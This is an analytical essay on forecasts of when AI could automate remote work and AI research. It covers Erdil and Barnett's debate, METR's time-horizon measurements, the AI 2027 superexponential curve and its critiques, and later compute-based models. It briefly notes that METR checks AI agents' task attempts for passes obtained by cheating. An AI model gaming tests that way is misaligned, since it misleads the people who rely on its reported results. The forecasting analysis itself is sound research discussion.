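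One of Erdil's reasons is that a lack of computing power no longer explains why models fall short of people. The human brain does very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so learning to be an adult takes around 10^24 operations. Since about 2022, AI developers have trained models with more computation than that, and on far more text than any person could read. If the models still lack basic human abilities, he concludes, the brain must have better ways of learning them, and he does not know how fast AI research is catching up.

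Patel asked why agency should be so difficult when reasoning had needed only a small fraction of the computing power used for models. Tamay Besiroglu, who joined Erdil for the interview, answered that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. Someone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and models fast enough to make long practice runs feasible. He thought agency might also look fairly simple once developers had made the supporting advances.

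Patel answered that developers had made many of them by 2025. They now had pretrained models to start from and knew how to apply RL to them, neither of which was true in 2015. Erdil was unconvinced. People had been similarly impressed by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, but attempts to apply its approach to mathematics and other fields had not worked very well. The comparison is a fair warning, but a language model starts with a good deal of knowledge about most jobs, while AlphaZero had none beyond its games.

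Agency may lag because models lack the right training data. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that existing models could become capable agents if someone from the future supplied a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of AI models making and carrying out plans. No such data existed, and he didn't know how to generate it or what it would cost. Barnett suggested starting from recordings of people at work and then using RL, which Erdil called probably the most promising approach he could see.

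It is also close to how OpenBrain trains Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, and Erdil and Barnett have since gone into business making RL environments. So the two camps largely agree on where to start, but disagree about how much has to be discovered afterwards and how long that will take.

### From the brain to a date

With no trend to extend, Erdil uses an estimate of how much useful computation could have taken place in evolutionary history as a very rough guide to how much AI developers might need. This gives a wide range, which he adjusts because developers have not succeeded with the amounts they have tried so far. Some of the remaining possibilities are within reach by 2030, when he thought a single model's training might use around 10^30 operations, but others lie far beyond that. Companies have to gather real-world data on a budget, whereas evolution had billions of years to test its designs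 in the real world.

He gave a 20–25% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by the end of the decade if this approach is basically right, and about 15% after allowing for the possibility that it is wrong. He also thought this was more likely to happen in the next five years than in any other five-year period, because computing power was growing so quickly. A median estimate of 20 or 30 years away can therefore still leave a real chance of a much earlier date.

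In the April essay, Erdil made a separate estimate of the computing power needed to run AI workers once they exist. He began with Moravec's paradox again. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, only about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like those of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for researching and writing reports. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work for which the brain is better adapted. The first systems that can do all remote work would then need at least as much computation as the people who do it now. His figures work out as follows:

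1. A brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so all the brains in the world perform about 10^25.
2. In 20 years, if prices keep falling at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations.
3. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy about 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or 10^26 a second, around ten times the total for human brains.

Erdil treats this as a good default for when AI work becomes more economically important than human work. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, roughly as many as four million human brains.

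The total has grown quickly since then. By early 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. One H100 is roughly comparable to one brain. Epoch AI estimated that the stock had tripled during 2025. If it tripled every year, it would reach 10^26 operations a second in about eight years. That pace is hard to sustain, because even the $10 trillion a year in Erdil's calculation is an enormous investment.

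Erdil's choice of target matters more than the growth rate. The argument is about people who do remote work, but his target includes every human brain, even those of children and farmers. If, for illustration, a billion people do work that could be remote, their brains would perform 10^24 operations a second. That is a hundredth of what he expects the world to be able to afford in 20 years, and AI chips would reach it in about four years at the 2025 rate of growth. He also says it is unclear whether AI will be more or less efficient than the brain.

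He defends the comparison by noting that in 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100, roughly the world's economic output per person, so a chip running AI was not yet producing much more value than a human brain. That makes the comparison a reasonable starting point, but the calculation is stronger evidence that a shortage of chips could delay full automation than it is for the specific date of 2045.

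The 30% chance of automation within ten years is based on extending the growth of AI revenue. If revenue kept growing without any slowdown, automation would arrive in roughly ten years, but Erdil doubts that growth will hold at that rate. He also doubts that AI will speed up progress much by automating its own research. He thinks AI research is not much easier to automate than remote work in general, and that progress depends on computing power and data as well as ideas.

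### Barnett's middle position

Barnett accepted most of Erdil's examples but was more optimistic than Erdil. On their podcast, he said his views were about as far from Erdil's as from those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was talking about Nobel-level AI within a year or two. Barnett thought the ordinary failures of agents showed that an economic transformation would take more than five years, but he saw no reason for it to take 30.

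His first objection was that AI had mastered one kind of ability after another. Games such as Go and StarCraft came in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such domains are left, mastering them at the same pace would take another 10 to 15 years. He also mentioned GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Within a year, models went from little better than guessing to beating the graduate students who had set the human standard. Barnett expected problems like Fraser's puzzles to be solved within a few years, while Erdil thought they would take longer.

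Erdil answered that training compute had grown by nine orders of magnitude while those abilities arrived, and couldn't keep growing at that rate for long. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained about one big ability for every three orders of magnitude, and that perhaps three or four orders remained before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. That would leave room for about one more big ability by 2030. Erdil guessed that it would be something other than agency, such as handling long contexts or working properly with images and sound. He also suspected that more was missing than anyone could list, because each advance had exposed another weakness.

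These counts show why the two men disagree, but they can't settle much. The forecast depends heavily on whether language is one ability or several, and there is no agreed way to tell.

Barnett's second objection was that solving coherence alone could be very valuable. Most jobs are continuous, and workers need to know what has already been done. An analyst who needed a full briefing every morning would be of little use, however clever. Barnett thought models that kept a consistent picture of their work over a long period could do a large share of real tasks, even without better vision or hearing. He admitted some doubt, because people had been predicting this improvement for a while and it kept falling short.

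Erdil agreed that it could easily be worth trillions of dollars a year, though he did not think it would produce explosive economic growth. This is a substantial concession, because his estimates of 20 and 30 years are for AI that can do all remote work, and AI that earned that much would already be doing a good part of that work.

Barnett thought the deeper disagreement was over transfer, or how much training on one kind of material helps with another. Before large language models existed, he would not have expected text prediction to produce a system that could follow an unfamiliar conversation in depth. That surprise made him more willing to believe that the remaining gaps would close too. Erdil thought reasoning models were best at combining knowledge they already had, which helps an agent less when something unexpected happens.

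Barnett also asked why Erdil, whose estimates kept getting shorter, didn't "update all the way". Erdil said he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. Critics and supporters of *AI 2027* have both had to revise their forecasts since then, and FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared successive forecasts by well-known researchers. Everyone in the comparison who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, which strengthens Barnett's challenge. During 2025, however, only one of them had moved earlier and several had moved later, so the direction of the next revision was harder to predict than Barnett implied.

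## What the measured trend in task length shows

Shortly before Erdil wrote in April 2025 that no benchmark measured how close AI was to doing remote jobs, METR published the closest thing to one, a chart of the best AI models' time horizons. Forecasters have been extrapolating from it ever since. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

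### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Models soon reach the top of an ordinary benchmark, and a score on one says little about a score on another. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale for very weak and very strong models, and chose the time that the same work takes a skilled person. METR proceeds in six steps:

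1. It collects tasks that a program can score. The 2025 paper used 170. In one that takes three seconds, the model picks out the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a trading tool run about thirty times faster.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.
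3. It runs each AI agent on each task several times, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and checks for attempts that passed by cheating.
4. For each agent, it fits a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
6. It plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

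The curve in step 4 is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (*h* / *t*)^β.

Suppose an agent passes 90% of its attempts at six-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks are 80 times as long and the odds are 36 times worse, so β is log 36 / log 80, or about 0.82. The odds are even at 88 minutes, which is the 50% horizon, and 4 to 1 at 16 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. METR has hundreds of results instead of two, so it uses a computer to find the *h* and β that make the actual passes and failures most probable. It gives each task less weight if the task belongs to a group of similar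 ones.

The slope in this example is close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages about 50% across tasks but can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures therefore come from kinds of work that it can't do at all, and running it again wouldn't help with those.

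### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

| METR published | Model | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | Original set |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original set |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Original set |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours, after a correction in March | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | New, harder set |

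Kwa and colleagues, who calculated the seven-month doubling time, already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. By August 2025 the faster pace was easier to see. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The original tasks were also becoming too short to measure the models. Most took a person eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in its February progress report. In January 2026 METR therefore released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, which confirmed that growth had been faster since 2023. It had 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with this set.

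The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses new, harder tasks. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, the horizon grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours in the twenty months between the two publications, which is a 32-fold increase, or five doublings at one every four months. At seven months per doubling, it would have reached only about six hours.

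Some press reports gave a higher figure than 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. The difference probably arises because "can finish" is a looser standard than finishing half the time. If its success rate fell with task length as it does for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task on 42–44% of attempts. Alternatively, someone may have rounded 27 hours, about three and a half working days, up to a week. The figure to use in a forecast is 27 hours.

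### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target / 27). The table counts from 20 November 2026, when METR published the update.

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours, the analyst's two weeks | 5.6 months (May 2027) | 11.0 months (October 2027) |
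| 167 hours, a work month | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (June 2028) |
| 2,000 hours, a work year | 22.4 months (October 2028) | 43.5 months (July 2030) |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Both columns now give earlier dates because the starting point is much higher. The next disputed question is whether the line will stay straight or bend upward.

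The dates are later if the work must be more reliable. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth as long. If the ratio stays in that range, agents will reach the same task lengths at 80% success 8 to 12 months later at the faster pace, or 16 to 23 months later at the slower one.

These dates are for tasks that would take a person a month, not for an agent working alone for a month. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

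They also aren't dates by which AI could replace an employee, because METR's testers come to a task with as little background as a new hire or a freelancer. If outsiders are 5 to 18 times slower than staff on the new tasks, as they were on METR's own software, work that takes an outsider 27 hours would take someone who knew the project between an hour and a half and five and a half hours. The analyst at the charity starts out as an outsider, but by day nine much of the analyst's value comes from knowing how this charity counts its donors.

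METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, so the donor report couldn't be one of them. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The charity would therefore learn very little from an 80-hour horizon in May 2027 about whether to hire an agent for those two weeks.

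The longest horizons in the table may not mean much either, if projects of that size can be divided up. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, by then at METR, considered the possibility that most year-long projects are also bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without seeing the whole might take two months. But if it worked for many software projects, the time between agents managing a work month and managing a work year could be much shorter than the table suggests.

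### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working and whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. The researchers also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimated human times, and found an even shorter doubling time.

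If messiness lowers the trend line without flattening it, agents will still become able to do messy work, but later than the chart suggests. This is the best reply to the complaint that the tasks are unrealistic. However, the researchers designed these checks to catch large differences, and say that the trend could still be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. Even the messiest tasks in the set could be scored by a program, and none involved a person changing the requirements days into the work.

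Figures from inside AI companies suggest a bigger problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did.

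Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's hours instead of using horizons that METR had measured. For the best models at the start of September, this gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's November figure is about the same, but at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still five to ten times shorter, the best models would be at roughly three to five hours, or 10 to 36 times the companies' figures. Naam discusses other objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a tenfold gap is too large to ignore. It would take a year to close at 3.6 months per doubling, and longer if real work is improving more slowly.

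### How rough the human times are

METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts, but people often fail. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on HCAST, the set that supplied most of the longer tasks. If four people give up on a task and a fifth solves it in three hours, METR records three hours, although most people would have needed longer. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes the agents' horizons too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Using testers who don't know the project has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer and horizons too long.

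The estimated times are even less accurate. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of single human attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, while 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks that look longest, because those will include many whose length someone overestimated. This inflates the measured horizons of the strongest models, since only they have horizons in that range.

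Opus 4.6 shows how much a single figure can move. METR's 95% confidence interval for it, as Cotra reported, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The March analysis then tried several changes:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Replace its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
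| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out published tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Surprisingly, a better record on easy tasks can shorten the 50% horizon. The curve predicts that a strong model will pass nearly all the very short tasks. When the model fails a few, the fitted curve is flatter and so stays high for long tasks as well. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply, so the 50% horizon drops to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. The tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons is therefore partly a result of how the curve is fitted.

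Almost all of the difference from leaving out the published tasks came from a few AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. The adjustment for errors in the human times is much less certain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

These corrections also change the apparent rate of progress in 2026. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is little more than one doubling in nine months, which would be a sharp slowdown. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really five to eight hours, horizons doubled about twice in that period, or once every four or five months. The 27 hours may need a similar correction, since Faisal says most human times in the new set are also estimates. An hour on METR's harder tasks may also not be quite equivalent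 to an hour on the old ones. The table of horizons is therefore not enough to determine how fast models improved during 2026, and METR's 3.6-month doubling time is a better guide than a comparison of any two rows.

Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of carrying the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if METR's testers were consistently slower or faster than typical people. A consistent error like this doesn't change the doubling time, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, the whole trend line moves up and its slope stays the same. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the forecast dates by about four months at the faster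 pace and eight at the slower one.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible source of such error, which is whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, the lengths of long tasks are underestimated relative to those of short ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

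Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tripling the human time doesn't make a task harder by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Elsewhere, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

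This weakens the case for extending a line from 2019, since some of the early doublings were easy to achieve. It casts much less doubt on recent growth, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, and the rise to 27 hours was in the range where longer tasks really are harder.

### A forecast and its correction

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The leading model, Opus 4.5, was at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by year's end. Recent growth looked faster, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

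Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out, and METR had estimated its time horizon at around 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but the results behind it impressed her. Of the 19 software tasks in the set that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted METR could build tasks long enough to measure this.

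METR's November figure of 27 hours is far closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her March one. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months for another six weeks, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within her January range and about a third of what she expected in March. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the March forecast, because she was guessing about tasks like those in METR's old set, and agents might manage longer tasks of that kind than of the new, harder kind. But on METR's published figures, her January forecast, which stayed close to the trend, was more accurate than the one she revised after a single striking model.

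## Whether the trend is exponential or faster than exponential

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a work year in late 2028. In their forecast for *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic also considered faster-than-exponential growth that would make horizons infinite soon after that. Lifland gave this a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave 10% to growth that slows down and the rest to a steady exponential.

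### Three curves

In a steady exponential trend, every doubling takes the same time. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). METR's original trend has this form, with *d* equal to about seven months.

The trend could also have changed speed once. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and have doubled every four months since. On METR's chart, this would look like a straight line that becomes steeper in 2024. Long horizons would arrive sooner than at the old rate, but the horizon would still be finite on every date.

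On a superexponential curve, the doublings keep getting quicker. Many different curves fit that description. Lifland and Jurkovic used one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, and allowed 4.5 months for the first doubling. The second then takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

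*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*d* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10*d* however many doublings there are. With *d* at 4.5, the limit is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, infinitely many doublings fit in before December 2028. Rearranged to give the horizon after *t* months, the formula becomes:

*H* = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

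At 45 months this divides by zero, and for later dates it gives no meaningful answer.

More generally, if each doubling takes a fraction *s* less time than the last, the limit is *d*/*s*. The next table keeps *d* at 4.5 months and varies *s*. It leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | 80% horizon of a work month | 80% horizon of ten work years | Infinite horizon |
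|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | September 2028 | April 2031 | Never |
| 5% | January 2028 | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% | July 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% | February 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 |

The middle column matters most because Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's was ten years. Going from 0% to 10% brings forward the date of reaching that horizon by three years. The first version of the forecast allowed initial doubling times from 2.5 to 9 months, but every superexponential simulation used exactly 10%. Lifland added uncertainty about that figure in May 2025. He also made superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons, and only a quarter of his simulations now had it from the start.

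### Why the line might bend upward

One argument for a faster-than-exponential trend is that long projects rely on general skills, so each doubling in task length should be easier to learn than the last. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from a work week to a work year would take about 60% as long as going from an hour to a work week, though both are increases of roughly forty- or fiftyfold. Nobody has measured whether this is true.

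Lifland later tested the figure against his own intuition. He estimated how hard doublings would be at various lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. He expected the effect to become substantial at horizons between weeks and months, and concluded that the formula bends too sharply at short horizons compared with long ones. If he is right, measured horizons of up to 27 hours are very weak evidence about whether the trend will bend later.

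*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) makes a more abstract argument. Some future AI will presumably beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must become faster than exponential at some point.

A physicist objected to this in the comments on AI Futures Project's blog, arguing that an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon is already superhuman, because a software engineer who spends a quarter of a forty-year career writing code does only ten years of coding. The AI's horizon could keep growing exponentially to a hundred years and then a thousand. Chess programs likewise still have finite ratings, though they passed the best humans long ago.

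The reply was a simple picture of how a horizon could become infinite. Suppose a person's results on a project improve steadily with time, from a starting level *h*₀ at a rate *h*. An AI starts higher, at *a*₀, but improves more slowly, at a rate *a*. The person catches up after:

*t* = (*a*₀ − *h*₀) / (*h* − *a*)

If the AI's head start is 1 and the person's rate is 1, an AI with a rate of 0.5 stays ahead for 2 units of time. At 0.9 it stays ahead for 10, and at 0.99 for 100. At a rate of 1 the person never catches up. Gradual improvement in the AI's rate, *a*, therefore makes the horizon rise steeply. The physicist replied that nobody's results keep improving at a constant rate, and that AI systems in particular gain less and less from extra time.

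The picture also measures something different from METR's horizon, which depends on how often an AI succeeds and doesn't require it to beat a person, as Lifland and Jurkovic themselves noted in a footnote. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for METR's human testers, its horizon stays finite even if it outperforms everyone. Lifland later answered that a very capable AI's success rate might level off above 80%, which would make its 80% horizon infinite. That is possible, but the argument gives no date for it.

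The other reason for an upward bend is that AI speeds up AI research. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa guessed that AI was doing between a quarter and a half of AI research work in January 2026. If people do the rest at their old pace, automating a share *f* of the work makes it 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.33 to 2 times for Kwa's range. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic's staff reported a larger speedup for coding alone, about fourfold on average. Progress speeds up by less than the work does, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. But the speedup would shorten doubling times even if every doubling were equally hard.

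### What titotal objected to

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. On the shape of the curve, titotal pointed out that Lifland and Jurkovic hadn't written down an equation or explained why they chose 10%, and that the date when the horizon becomes infinite, *d*/*s*, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

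Lifland replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. He thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a far shorter horizon should start with a far longer doubling time. The arithmetic is consistent with this. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, and if each was 10% quicker than the last, the first must have taken about 16 years. The horizon would then take more than 160 years to become infinite. The nanosecond result therefore shows that the curve's date depends entirely on *d* and *s*, not that the curve is absurd.

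When titotal ran the forecast backwards, the superexponential version, with AI's effect on research included, missed METR's data badly. It also implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, which would mean that early chatbots had slowed researchers down.

Much of this came from a bug. The code was supposed to increase AI's contribution to research gradually, from a speed of 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times. At the halfway point, Lifland had intended 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug made his median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the steady exponential fit worse. Lifland's team admitted that the better fit was partly luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

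A rough check shows that past data do little to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, has an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds in METR's data. Running the superexponential formula back from 15 minutes in March 2025, without any research speed-up, gives about 4 seconds. A steady seven-month doubling time gives about 3 seconds. A steady 4.5-month doubling time gives a seventh of a second, so horizons can't have been doubling that quickly all along. The superexponential and seven-month curves fit about equally well, even though the superexponential curve becomes infinite in 2028.

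The critique by titotal made the same point more carefully by fitting two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but one curve reached an infinite time horizon before 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months in that year. This is the most serious objection because it applies to any forecast that extends one such curve for several years.

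Lifland agreed that the team's thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped and badly presented. The team had also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it as evidence for such growth, an argument it now considers mistaken. If companies used to hold models back for longer, progress between models was slower than their release dates suggest. The team also apologised for a widely shared graph that its forecasting model hadn't produced. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%, and a separate bug had distorted the curve.

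The changes, together with corrections suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland kept the superexponential curve and said that, after more thought, he should have put more than 45% on superexponential growth. He also rejected titotal's view that people shouldn't base major decisions on models like this one, arguing that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone. But he agreed with titotal that METR's recent data supported the curve only weakly, and said he relied mainly on the conceptual arguments. Someone who finds those arguments unconvincing has no particular reason to use his curve.

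### From calendar time to effective compute

In the new model, released in December 2025, horizons grow with effective compute (training compute plus better algorithms), not simply with time as before. Horizons take longer to double if a shortage of chips, money or researchers slows the growth of effective compute, and less time if AI speeds up research.

In the new forecast, the old 10% becomes a "doubling difficulty growth factor", written here as *g*. Each doubling of the horizon takes *g* times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. When *g* is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. When *g* is below 1, growth is superexponential, and when it is above 1, growth gradually slows. The old forecast used 0.9 in its superexponential runs, and Lifland's median in the new one is 0.92.

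The size of the effect depends on how much the horizon has to grow. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that the model's website set the default 80% horizon for an Automated Coder at 130 years. Reaching that from half an hour takes 19 doublings, counting 2,000 hours to a work year. Those doublings take as much progress as about 10 at the present difficulty if *g* is 0.92, and as much as 19 if *g* is 1. With *g* at 1, many of them fall in the 2030s, when the model has computing power and research staff growing more slowly.

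This is why a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who set *g* to 1 did not get an Automated Coder until 2042. Kwa found that changing this one number could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo, who thought a shorter horizon would be enough, reported that a pure exponential moved his date only from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they seemed to have done recently, the exponential gave 2030.

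Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to pin this number down. His model leaves them out, and has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in AI Futures Project's model. It assumes that AI software efficiency is growing about fivefold a year at the start of 2026, and that each improvement automates more of AI research, though the share automated never reaches 100%. Although the model has no superexponential growth in capabilities, its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032.

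So a forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s doesn't need a superexponential curve. Kwa's numbers are educated guesses that he says he put together in about 15 hours, and they describe AI research, not remote work in general. Still, his result suggests that the curve matters a great deal to whether automation comes in 2028 and much less to whether it comes within ten years. People arguing over *AI 2027* often conflated these two questions.

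### Other ways to set the date

By mid-2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland no longer relied on time horizons alone, partly because forecasters disagreed so strongly about *g*. They added two measures that avoid this problem.

The measure the forecasters trust most is coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

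Nobody has measured uplift well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Still, an error in uplift matters less than an error in *g*. If uplift was 1.2 instead of 2, reaching 20 would take about 33 months, only a year longer.

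The other measure is revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points that the best models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect when an Automated Coder arrives, allowing for slower growth. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

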